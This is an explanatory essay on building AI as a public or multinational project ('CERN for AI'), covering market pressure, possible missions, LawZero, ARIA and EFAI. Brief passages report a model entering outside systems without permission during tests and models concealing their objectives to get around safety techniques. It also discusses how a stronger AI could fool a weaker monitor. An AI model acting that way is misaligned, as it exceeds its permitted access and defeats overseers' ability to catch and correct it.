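# Building safe AI as a public or multinational project

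## Why build AI outside the market

A public AI project builds AI systems, is mainly funded and governed by one or more governments, and does not depend on sales. Almost all of the most capable AI systems today come from companies, which must sell access to them or persuade investors that they soon will. Since at least 2017, scientists and politicians have proposed a public alternative, often called a "CERN for AI" after the particle physics laboratory that European states fund together. Some want a complementary project, which would operate while companies continue to build their own systems. A few want an exclusive project, which would be the only body allowed or able to build the most capable ones. The safety case for either is that a developer with no customers to lose could be more careful.

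### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. It is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights, have the network predict the next piece of text or other data, and adjust the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After enough repetitions, the network can write, program and answer questions. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model.

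All this takes compute, meaning specialised chips and time on them. Engineers count the size of a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for the language models behind chatbots is

total FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of text fragments in the training data).

By this rule, training a hypothetical model with 200 billion weights on 20 trillion fragments of text would take 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On chips that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second but manage 40% of that in practice, this comes to about 17 million GPU-hours. (A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, and computing centres often budget in this unit.) A developer would need about 7,700 such chips to finish in three months. Frontier runs now use more compute than this, and before each one researchers use a good deal more on smaller experiments to find out which design and data are worth the expense.

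After this process, a model can predict text but is not yet a good assistant. In a second phase, developers train it on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its answers, and tasks that a program can grade. This phase includes much of the work on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Nobody has a method that guarantees alignment. Developers then test what the model can do and whether it would help with a cyberattack, for example. The tests themselves can be risky. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, has disclosed that its model got into real outside systems without permission during security tests, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*.

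### Who makes them and who pays

In late 2026 the best-known frontier developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American, and their main foreign rivals are Chinese companies. Anthropic's accounts became public in October, when it filed an S-1, the prospectus US law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Nolan reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same period, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge on notes that had risen in value. The operating loss was $693 million, and operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. The company had 5,300 employees.

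OpenAI's sales are of the same order. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put its annualized revenue at over $40 billion in August, triple that of a year earlier, and Anthropic's at a reported $65 billion by the end of July. OpenAI's growth has since stalled. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

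Sales on this scale still do not cover what the developers have promised to spend. Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors and has compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These commitments are more than five times what it has raised and equal about twelve years of sales at July's rate. A company in this position has to keep growing, which requires models that customers prefer to its competitors'.

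### The argument from market pressure

The first argument for public development is that safety work takes resources a developer could use to make money. Compute used to probe a model for hidden flaws can't be used to make it more capable. Months of testing delay a model's release while rivals sell their newer models. Turning away dangerous customers also reduces revenue. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, which would be around a billion dollars on first-half sales.

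A company that bears such costs alone may then lose business to one that does not. Anthropic gave roughly this reason in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, sets beside the $30 billion the company raised that same month. In place of the promise came goals that Anthropic itself calls nonbinding, regular risk reports, and some safeguards recast as recommendations to the whole industry. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 the same way: Anthropic will let outside evaluators in on its own initiative, but will slow down only if the others do. A company's stated reason is weak evidence of its real one, of course, and "our competitors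 would win" is a convenient thing to believe. There is some sign that customers do move, though. Anthropic's growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to a spell in which its models were less good than OpenAI's for practical work. (Most companies would be glad of such a slump.)

Besides competition, a second problem is that much of the benefit of safety goes to people who never buy anything from the developer. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, most of the victims will have no dealings with the company. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. A company can lose no more than it owns, so harm beyond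 that sum does not enter its accounts. The same problem affects useful knowledge. Chatham House, the London policy institute, lists tests of model robustness, auditing tools and datasets for detecting harmful bias as public goods that profit-driven companies might undersupply. Everyone can use them once they exist, so the firm that paid for them earns little.

A small calculation keeps the two halves apart. Suppose a safety measure costs a company *c*. It brings the company a gain *b*, from fewer embarrassing failures for example, and everyone else a gain *e*. If rivals skip the measure, the company also loses sales worth *s* to them. Acting alone, it will adopt the measure only if

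*b* > *c* + *s*.

For society as a whole the lost sales cancel out, since the rivals pick them up, and the measure is worth having if

*b* + *e* > *c*.

With invented values of *c* = $100 million, *b* = $70 million, *s* = $200 million and *e* = $500 million, the company would lose $230 million by adopting a measure that leaves the world $470 million better off. If all its rivals agreed to adopt it too, the competitive pressure would disappear and *s* would fall to zero, but the company would still lose $30 million.

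A funder that does not depend on sales can, in principle, ignore *s* and count *e* in full. It could delay a model for a year, or choose a less capable design that its researchers understand better. Ian Hogarth, as chair of the UK's AI Safety Institute, argued for a similar international research institution, where researchers would work in a controlled setting without the profit motive.

### Premises open to doubt

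The argument is valid, but each of its inputs is empirical. One input is the cost of safety. Alignment includes making models do what users intend, which users pay for. Training on human ratings, now a standard method, made chatbots more useful as well as less offensive. If most valuable safety work is like this, *b* is large and companies will do it unprompted. Work on rarer and worse failures probably sells less well. It may also be getting harder, since Anthropic reports that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives.

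It is also unclear how much business an AI company loses by being cautious. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said in February that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic has warned investors that the dispute could drive customers away, yet its half-year revenue was more than thirteen times that of the year before. Because this is one firm in a booming market, its growth is weak evidence of what would happen in a tighter one.

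The same dispute bears on the premise that looks safest, that a government would be more cautious because it doesn't depend on sales. In this case, a government pressed for looser restrictions. Governments still have elections, budgets and rivals. Chatham House describes relations between the US and China, home to most leading AI developers, as arguably a new cold war that is feeding a technological arms race. A public laboratory in that race might face a pressure much like *s*, measured in military or economic advantage.

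Unless the public project is exclusive, people can go on using the more capable commercial models, so a safer system brings the benefit *e* only if they switch to it or companies adopt its methods. Chatham House thinks a safety-minded institution would be unlikely to control the most capable systems and would depend on companies to tell it how those systems work. It adds that some risks become apparent only once people use an application. A laboratory outside the market with few users would be badly placed to see those risks.

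### Regulation, subsidy and purchase

Governments have other ways to influence AI, which are easily confused with public development. One political programme contains all of them. In *Europe's Choice*, the guidelines on which she stood for a second term as President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen (2024) promised stricter enforcement of the EU's digital laws, supercomputer time for AI start-ups and industry, a strategy for using AI in public services such as healthcare, and a European AI research body.

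Under regulation, companies still choose what to build and pay for it, within limits that the state sets and enforces. In the terms used above, a rule that binds every competitor removes *s*, and it can compel measures that would be unprofitable, provided officials know which measures to require. A public developer does not need to know which measures other developers' models require, but its work does not constrain those developers. Chatham House states that a CERN-like institution would not replace regulation.

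Computing subsidies for start-ups may give a country AI companies that it would otherwise lack, but those companies will face the same customers and competitors as everybody else. If market pressure makes developers rush, the subsidies will add more developers who are under that pressure.

Hospitals and ministries that use AI usually buy it. They can write conditions into the contract, but the seller trains the model and keeps the weights, and either side may withdraw. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about such conditions. Of the items on von der Leyen's list, only the research body would let public institutions decide what kind of system to build. Real projects can mix these approaches, for example by combining public computing with private money.

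### Where the idea came from

One early call for a project of this kind was motivated mainly by slow progress in AI, rather than by safety. Gary Marcus, who had researched AI in universities and founded a start-up that Uber bought, made the case in a July 2017 *New York Times* opinion piece, *Artificial Intelligence Is Stuck. Here's How to Move It Forward*. His example was machine reading, which would need advances in parsing sentences, representing knowledge and drawing inferences, each a lifetime's work for a university laboratory. Companies had the resources, he argued, but pressure to show quarterly results meant they tended to work on narrow problems such as placing advertisements. Marcus looked "with envy" at the physicists of CERN, with their thousands of scientists and billions of dollars, and proposed an international mission to teach machines to read. He wanted the result to be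 a public good "rather than the property of a privileged few" (quoted from the Asharq Al-Awsat reprint).

The piece does not use the phrase "CERN for AI" or make the safety argument. Its forecast has also held up poorly. Marcus mentioned OpenAI as a tiny effort with about 50 staff, but companies like it went on to build machines that read. The point about funding has held up better. In the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), seven European governments and the European Commission, which launched a non-profit AI laboratory on 2 December 2026, described its research as too long-term for venture capital alone and too demanding in computing power for universities.

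The phrase "CERN for AI" was in use in Brussels policy circles by 2021 at the latest. Stix (2021), surveying EU policy on AI, listed it as one of three prominent proposals for a European AI laboratory. The concern was Europe's standing, since researchers were leaving and American start-ups attracted about six times as much venture capital as European ones.

Competitiveness was still the main concern in July 2024, when von der Leyen proposed a European AI Research Council in which "we can pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". The proposal appeared in a chapter on prosperity and competitiveness. By September journalists were calling it a "CERN for AI". The Next Web's *CERN for AI may be the EU's 'last chance'* (2024) quoted Bálint Pataki of the International Center for Future Generations, a Belgian think tank, who thought it might be the EU's last chance to catch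 up with foreign developers. But the think tank's own list of desirable features began with research on making AI trustworthy, so by then both competitiveness and trustworthiness were motives for the project.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, described a different purpose for such a project at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if every other company agreed to one. He replied "I think so" and described an "international CERN equivalent for AI", in which the best researchers would take the last steps towards artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most mental work) together and with scientific rigour. Philosophers, economists and social scientists would help decide what the technology should be for. The blog post *Hassabis on the future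 of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright, who remarked that this is easy to say while nobody expects the other companies to agree. Hassabis himself had said that restraint by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

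## Deciding what the project should build

Marcus, von der Leyen and Hassabis all invoked CERN, but for quite different purposes. A government that does the same must first decide what its project will build, because that choice determines the project's cost, staffing and security. Researchers who test other developers' models can do much of their work on rented computers, but a team that trains frontier models needs a large computing centre and has to protect it from foreign spies.

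According to a comment under the essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, the Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that had used the label "CERN for AI". The institute reportedly found four meanings: a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international institute that tests models for safety, a way to keep Europe competitive in computing, and a joint project to build frontier models. The commenter drafted the comment with an AI model and gave no count for each meaning, so it is only a rough guide to the catalogue. GCSP, a security-policy centre also in Geneva, invited the institute's Kevin Kohler to a debate on a similar choice between frontier training, socially useful applications, and fundamental or safety research.

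A vague mission can help a project win political support. CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, has campaigned since 2018 for a hub that would do research on all aspects of AI, keep close links to industry and reflect European values. Rüland's *How to lobby for large international science projects* describes how the campaign won over several members of the European Parliament. It also made an enemy of ELLIS, a rival group of researchers who wanted a network of sites and were competing for the same limited EU money. But a mission this broad would give the project's managers no grounds for turning anything down. Darryl Wright, who compared such proposals for a course on AI governance, found it unclear whether their goal was safety or capability.

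Two academic papers distinguish the possible missions more clearly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) separates a "CERN for Frontier AI", a "CERN for AI for Good" and a "CERN for AI Safety". *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI Safety Project, which would do research, and a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would acquire or develop advanced systems and share them. Neither paper has a separate category for a trustworthy model that trails the frontier, which would be a fourth mission.

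Much of the difference in their cost comes from the lag each can tolerate, meaning the time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and the public project reaching it. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, as chips get cheaper and methods improve. If a frontier run costs *C* today, a project that reaches the same level *L* years later would pay about

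*C* × 10^(−*L*/2).

A $1 billion run would then cost about $320 million after one year and $100 million after two. These estimates are from 2023 and rest partly on image recognition, so costs could fall at quite a different rate for today's models. They also leave out the cost of research. A follower saves money by using methods that others have discovered, but a project that wants a fundamentally different kind of model has to pay for its own research.

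### Safety research on other people's models

The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues describe would have plenty of compute, good engineers and agreements with leading developers for access to their models, so it would not need a frontier model of its own. Its specialists would work on making advanced systems more reliable and harder to misuse. They would succeed if developers and regulators adopted their methods, such as a test that exposes a dangerous ability before release, or a training technique that removes it. The project would not need customers because it would give these methods away.

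Its supporters argue that companies spend too little on safety research. The Centre for Future Generations, Pataki's think tank, estimates that safety gets about 2% of the AI industry's research budget, compared with 50–90% in other industries. Those figures depend heavily on what counts as safety work, and an aircraft maker would probably include work that an AI company classifies as product quality.

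The weak point is that companies own the models. A visiting researcher with deep access could copy the weights, train an imitation on the model's outputs, or learn enough about its design to rebuild it. Companies have good commercial reasons to refuse such access, and a leak could also spread dangerous abilities. Ho and colleagues suggest giving researchers only the access their work requires. Researchers can test a model's abilities, or attack it to find its failures, through an API, the online channel that paying customers use. Those who study a network's internal computations do need the weights, but perhaps not those of the newest model. Limiting access in this way would make agreements easier to reach, but it would help less with failures that first appear in the newest models, which are the most important failures for a safety project to catch.

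A second objection from the same paper is that the project would draw safety researchers away from the companies building the risky systems. Researchers inside those companies may understand the systems better and can raise concerns before a release. The paper's first two authors worked at Google DeepMind, which would stand to lose staff, but the concern is reasonable regardless. Joint appointments between the project and the companies would ease it.

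*A CERN for AI is a distraction* objects to the mission itself. It argues that the main bottleneck in AI safety is enforcement and political will, so a research centre without power over companies would not change their incentives. In the earlier calculation, good research can lower *c*, the cost of a safety measure, but a company that adopts the measure still loses *s*, the sales that go to less careful rivals. The objection is strongest for measures that slow a product down and weaker for techniques that are nearly free, which companies have much less reason to ignore.

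### Open models and services

The "AI for Good" version in Sastry and colleagues' paper would apply AI to public goods such as clean energy and medical research. Ho and colleagues give three reasons why companies might neglect such work. The companies' models may serve some languages and places badly, their prices may exclude poorer users, and they may restrict access to protect trade secrets, which stops others from building useful things on top of the models. For instance, a health ministry might want a model that works in a language with few paying customers and runs on the ministry's own computers, so that patient records never leave them.

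The users would be ministries, hospitals, schools, charities and local firms, and the project would measure its success by whether clinics made better referrals or pupils learned more. For most of the users' tasks, such as drafting a letter or sorting a form, once a model is good enough, it matters little whether a cleverer one exists.

The project might not need to train a model. Ho and colleagues compare their Collaborative to Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which funds innovation and negotiates bulk contracts for low-income countries. A public project could likewise contract for access to commercial models. Buying access would give the project less control than developing its own model, unless it held the weights.

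Once a model's weights are public, anyone can run and alter it, and the release cannot be undone. Sastry and colleagues would publish a model's weights only when the risks appear low enough, perhaps after more capable models have overtaken it. A project that trails the frontier will often meet this condition, since its model adds little danger if stronger ones are already freely available.

Giving poorer countries access to the technology may be easier than helping them benefit from it. Ho and colleagues expect that these countries would also need training, infrastructure and local businesses able to use it, all of which cost money. They doubt such a project would compete well with other kinds of development aid.

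Scientists are a harder group to satisfy. After OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, Dimitris Koukoulopoulos (2026) called on researchers in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* to quickly build an institutional response. A mathematician who has to compete with such a system has little use for a model two years behind it. A project founded to provide a public service would face constant pressure to keep up with the most advanced models if researchers like this were its main users.

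### The frontier itself

Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, favours the most ambitious mission. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he describes a single civilian effort, possibly spread over several sites, in which many countries and companies would pool resources to develop AI safely, securely and in the global interest. He says he is not sure it is the right overall plan.

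To succeed, such a project would have to stay no more than a few months behind the best commercial models for as long as it ran. Sastry and colleagues suggest that the project could keep the weights and let customers in member countries send requests through an API. Alternatively, it could give the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which would adapt the model for local use and would need extremely strong security against theft.

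Ho and colleagues hope that a coalition could gain diplomatic benefits by offering access to its technology in return for stricter regulation or limits on military AI. Its members would also have less to fear from falling behind in a race between states, and its experts would get a head start in studying the threats that other people's systems will soon pose. All these benefits depend on the coalition's systems roughly matching the best ones built elsewhere. For example, a country will not give up much for access to a model if it can buy a better one from a company.

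The project would also have to control what it built. The systems best able to protect against dangerous AI would probably come from highly capable general models. Ho and colleagues point out that such models would be exceptionally dangerous in the wrong hands. They suggest that members might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, but excluding them would weaken the project's claim to act for everybody.

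Sastry and colleagues suggest that each new frontier developer may bring large fixed costs for safety and security, which would make it efficient to concentrate the work in one place. They also give the counterargument that several teams trying different safety methods may learn faster. Only an exclusive project, such as the single facility for all frontier training that the Future of Life Institute (2024) has proposed, would save these fixed costs, because a complementary project would add one more developer to the existing ones.

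*A CERN for AI is a distraction* claims that, without a pause, a new laboratory would stay two or three generations behind the leading models. The essay does not derive this figure, and a very large budget might narrow the gap. But a government could spend as much as the leading laboratories and still end up with a weaker model.

### A trustworthy model behind the frontier

A project could instead accept a lag from the start and spend its effort on reliability. The best-known European plan does this only in part. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, makes trustworthy models the mission and would spread the work over several research bets, but it also calls for frontier-scale compute. *Building CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, the same think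 tank hopes for world-leading models and a "multi-trillion euro market share". A project with that goal would soon have to please customers and compete with rivals.

The project also needs to define "trustworthy", because otherwise any model can qualify. One workable test is whether outsiders can check a stated claim about the model's behaviour, such as that events it gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. The users would be people for whom a failure is worse than a weaker answer, though how much weaker the answer can be depends on the job.

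A model a year or two old would often be good enough for public services. A benefits office that wants help summarising case files needs to know how often the summaries leave out something important. A public developer could measure this on real cases and publish the result.

Having a weaker model matters more in cyber defence, because attackers can use the best model they can get. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The public model finds 70 of them, and an attacker's stronger model finds the same 70 and another 20. If the defenders repair everything their model finds, the attacker is left with 20 openings instead of 90. This is a real improvement, though one opening may be enough for an attack. Defenders do have some advantages, since they can read the program's source code and start looking for flaws before it goes into use. Ho and colleagues list repairing security flaws in critical infrastructure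 among the protective uses of a public system.

A weaker model can also check a stronger one wherever checking is easier than doing. Suppose an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) takes a million actions, of which 100 are dangerous. A checker that catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 80 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. People would soon stop reading the alarms. If it wrongly flagged only 0.01%, there would be about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of all alarms would be real. A good checker therefore needs very accurate judgement on a narrow question more than broad ability. It also has to resist a stronger system that is trying to fool it, and it could fail to do so if it lags too far behind that system.

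Safety researchers could study a weaker model. The project could give them the model's weights, training data and earlier versions, which companies seldom share. Findings about a small model may not hold for a larger one, so the researchers would still need some access to frontier models.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Ordinary methods may not make AI reliable enough for these uses. Two research programmes are trying to achieve this by designing AI differently. Both suit non-commercial funding because their designs leave out abilities that customers currently pay for.

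Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, founded LawZero, which *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) describes as a non-profit with modest means and ambitious aims. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio asks whether it is wise to keep imitating humans, with their biases, moral weaknesses and capacity for deception, as machines approach or surpass human competence. He proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026) divides agency into affordances (the means of acting on the world), goal-directedness and intelligence. LawZero wants to limit the first two and increase the third.

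The design starts with the training data. If a web page states that a supplement cures headaches, an ordinary model learns to produce similar sentences. LawZero would instead record that the claim appears on the page and treat its truth as a separate unknown. The model then has to work out why somebody wrote it. The supplement may work, or the writer may be selling it. The model therefore treats goals that appear in human writing as facts about the writers to explain, rather than as goals to copy.

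LawZero then trains the model towards the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory).

Suppose the model starts by giving the supplement a 10% chance of working. It estimates that such a page would appear with probability 50% if the supplement works and 20% if it does not. The page is therefore weak evidence that the supplement works, and reading it should raise the model's estimate to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.18), or about 22%.

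LawZero also never rewards the model for the effects of its predictions, so training gives it no incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts. A published forecast of a bank run can start one, and a system rewarded whenever its published forecasts came true could learn to make such forecasts.

One intended use is as a guardrail. Another AI system proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm, and a simple program blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The difficulty is that several theories of the world may fit the data. Suppose that a system proposes to open a valve in a chemical plant. Theory A has a weight of 90% and implies a 0.1% chance of an accident, theory B has 9% and implies 2%, and theory C has 1% and implies 60%. The average is

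0.9 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.6 ≈ 0.9%,

which would pass a limit of 1%. A more careful rule uses the worst theory that is still plausible. If every theory with a weight of at least 5% counts as plausible, theory B decides, and the rule blocks the action. If the cut-off is 1%, theory C decides, and the same rule will block a great many harmless actions as well. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, lists a 2025 conference paper that derives bounds in a similar spirit, by searching for cautious but plausible hypotheses. Its authors end with open problems that stand between the theory and a practical guardrail.

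LawZero's newest result is a formal argument that the predictor would not develop hidden goals. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many different questions. LawZero's researchers argue that such patterns are rare among the random weights that training starts from, and that nothing in training directly rewards them. From this and some assumptions about the training process, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a predictor whose guarded use carries more than a chosen level of harm. The result depends on those assumptions, and experiments would have to test whether a large network trained on imperfect data satisfies them. LawZero states that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor.

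That last exclusion also reduces capability the most. A pure predictor can estimate whether a repair will work but cannot carry it out, and much of the demand for AI is for systems that do the work themselves. LawZero is now researching agentic extensions, which might restore some of the lost usefulness but would need their own safety argument.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a state funder of high-risk research, designed its Safeguarded AI programme around a stricter standard, borrowed from the engineering of aircraft and railway signals. Before acting, an AI system would have to supply a mathematical proof that its plan is safe enough.

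This requires a model of the relevant part of the world, a precise definition of harm, and a verifier, which is a program that checks the proof. Let *M* be the set of world models that engineers consider possible and ε the highest acceptable risk. The system may carry out a plan only if the verifier confirms that

P(harm | plan, *m*) ≤ ε for every *m* in *M*.

For an electricity grid, the models would contain the physics of power flow and the possible ranges of demand and equipment failure. Harm might mean that the frequency strays more than 1% from normal. A powerful AI system, which nobody has to trust, would search for a cheaper way to run the grid and for a proof that it stays within the limits. If it found no proof, a simpler, less efficient controller would take over.

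The Scientist AI would learn its model of the world from data, so it could in principle answer questions on almost any subject, but people would have to trust that it had learned well. ARIA's design instead relies on models that engineers can read and dispute, but it only works where someone can write down the relevant facts and define harm precisely. That is feasible for a power grid, but probably not for a chatbot that advises bereaved people.

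The proof also holds only for the models in *M*. If none of them includes an intruder who falsifies meter readings, the guarantee does not cover that case. Advances in AI make the search for proofs easier, since systems like the one whose Navier–Stokes solution alarmed Koukoulopoulos should be able to help. They help less with the harder job of deciding whether the world model is right. The bounds in the Mila paper are also relevant to this problem, because they address the case where nobody knows which hypothesis is true.

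### What each mission requires

A project can combine missions. For instance, Ho and colleagues expect that a Frontier AI Collaborative would also do safety research. The most demanding mission then determines the project's cost, and its secrecy may hinder the other missions. The entries below are judgements based on this section's arguments, and the cost ratios use the tenfold fall every two years.

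| Mission | Required capability | Compute | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research on other people's models | No frontier model of its own, but access to companies' models and sometimes their weights | Moderate, for tests and experiments | High for companies' weights and methods, low for safety findings |
| Open models and services | Good enough for the task; a lag of a year or two is often acceptable | Low to adapt an existing model, much higher to train one | Low, after checks for misuse |
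| Trustworthy model behind the frontier | Behaviour that outsiders can check; less lag for cyber defence and for checking other AI systems | About a third of the cost of a frontier run at a one-year lag and a tenth at two years, plus the project's own research | Moderate: methods open to scrutiny, weights protected if they would help attackers |
| The frontier itself | Parity with the best companies, or a lag of a few months at most | Full frontier training runs and experiments, repeated for each new generation | Very high for weights and methods |

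## What governments have started so far

Governments have started several AI projects, and few keep to one of these missions. The newest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit laboratory that seven states and the European Commission launched in Paris on 2 December 2026. The EU also has RAISE, an older and smaller programme for AI in science. The US is organising its national laboratories around AI through the Genesis Mission, and Switzerland has released a complete language model. LawZero and the UK's ARIA programme have safety as their main purpose but much smaller budgets.

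### EFAI

The founding states are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. In the Élysée communiqué, they and the Commission describe a laboratory that would look "beyond large language models", practise open science, keep talented researchers in Europe and produce start-ups.

EFAI would begin with more than €1 billion. Its founding private partners have made an initial commitment of €800 million over five years. They include Schwarz Digits, the digital arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, and the American chip designer AMD. The participating states would add 100 million GPU-hours a year on public computers, also for five years. The figures in press reports match those in the communiqué.

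The companies have committed their money, but the states are only "planning" to provide the computing time. *IA*, an article in the Luxembourg business magazine Paperjam, reports that the states have not yet agreed what each will contribute. The Commission has promised to speed up the approvals that EFAI's legal body needs before it can be set up.

Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start, and Paperjam also gives 2027. Telecompaper says the laboratory will study frontier AI models, which is not quite what the governments promise. A laboratory looking for a successor to today's methods might produce nothing comparable to a commercial chatbot for years without having failed. EFAI has no model yet. Its advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according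 to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

It is not obvious that EFAI counts as a public project at all, since companies may supply up to four-fifths of its initial money. The answer depends on what the computing time is worth. Suppose that the first €1 billion is all cash and that public bodies pay the €200 million that the companies do not. Over five years the states would also give 500 million GPU-hours. The public contribution would then exceed the private one if a GPU-hour is worth more than

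(€800 million − €200 million) ÷ 500 million = €1.20.

Renting a recent AI chip has usually cost more than the €1.20-an-hour threshold, so governments would probably be the main funders if they deliver all the chip hours. If they deliver only half, the threshold doubles to €2.40 and it becomes doubtful that they would be.

The cash is modest by industry standards. Anthropic took in about €1 billion every twelve days in the first half of 2026, while EFAI's private partners are spreading most of their contribution over five years. The money may still be enough for original research, which can start with small experiments, but it would not pay for competing with the leading companies for long.

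The communiqué opens with the aims of industrial competitiveness, scientific leadership, "democratic resilience" and technological sovereignty, but not safety. EFAI's researchers could still work on safety, and a non-profit laboratory that publishes its results would be a reasonable place to do so. But if a manager had to choose between a safety project and a promising start-up, those aims would favour the start-up.

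### An earlier plan for reliable models

Safety was more prominent in what appears to be EFAI's forerunner, the European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission announced in November 2025. It was also to be a public-private non-profit. *Frontier AI initiative*, an assessment by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), quotes the announcement as promising models that would be "more reliable" as well as more capable, and "more aligned with our values". The last phrase seems to refer more to European culture than to technical alignment. CFG wanted the founders to define it more precisely, as models whose workings people can interpret, which hold up under unusual conditions, and which leave humans in control.

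According to MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, the initiative's early research priorities included agentic AI, reinforcement learning, physical AI (systems that control robots and other machines) and world models. Agentic systems and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, are both central to what companies already sell. LawZero's design, by contrast, limits goal-directed behaviour. World models are more promising for safety because ARIA's method depends on them, but a neural network that has learned to predict video would not be readable enough for ARIA's engineers.

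CFG's case for the initiative was that a non-profit could escape the pressure to "release or perish" and try methods that companies have little reason to explore. But the same assessment says the founders meant to hand over successful projects once "private capital can take over". Research would then leave the public laboratory at about the time it became useful, and its new owners would face customers and competitors like any other company. Safety practices that depended on being outside the market might not continue under those owners.

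The other is secrecy. CFG thinks the laboratory should do "security-sensitive and dual-use work" in-house and protect it from spies. Dual-use research has both civilian and military or harmful applications. EFAI's founders have instead promised open science. A laboratory can publish some results and withhold others, but one that recruited its staff and partners by promising openness will find it harder to withhold a result that turns out to be dangerous.

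The plan also slipped. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*, reported in January that the launch was due in late March. If EFAI is the same project, it arrived eight months late, with five more states on board. CFG puts the growth in the cost of developing a frontier model at 3.5 times a year. At that rate, eight months multiply the cost by

3.5^(8/12) ≈ 2.3,

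so the extra members would have had to more than double the budget just to keep the same purchasing power at the frontier. This matters less if EFAI really does avoid competing there. As late as July 2026, OECD's *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026), an entry in the register of AI policies kept by that club of mostly rich countries, described the initiative as a way to coordinate European research, infrastructure and governance, which is a good deal vaguer than a laboratory.

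The setting of the launch also suggested continued competition. EFAI appeared alongside industrial projects from Airbus, Siemens, Mistral and other large companies, and 80 companies presented some 30 further projects worth more than €3 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. President Macron told the conference, "we can win this race and we want to win this race". A public laboratory has no shareholders to demand a quick release, but political leaders may still press for one.

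### RAISE and the European contests

RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe) is closer to the research council that von der Leyen promised in 2024. The Commission started it as a pilot in November 2025 to pool and coordinate resources for developing AI and using it in research (Gülen, 2025, *EU launches €107M RAISE virtual institute to accelerate AI-driven science*). It is a virtual institute, so it supports scientists where they already work.

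The RAISE pilot has a budget of €107 million. Gülen's article lists €600 million for access to AI gigafactories (very large computing centres that the EU is planning) as part of the pilot, but that money must come from another budget line. The article also mentions €75 million to train AI researchers. If that is part of the pilot, it takes up 70% of the budget, and RAISE is currently mostly a training programme.

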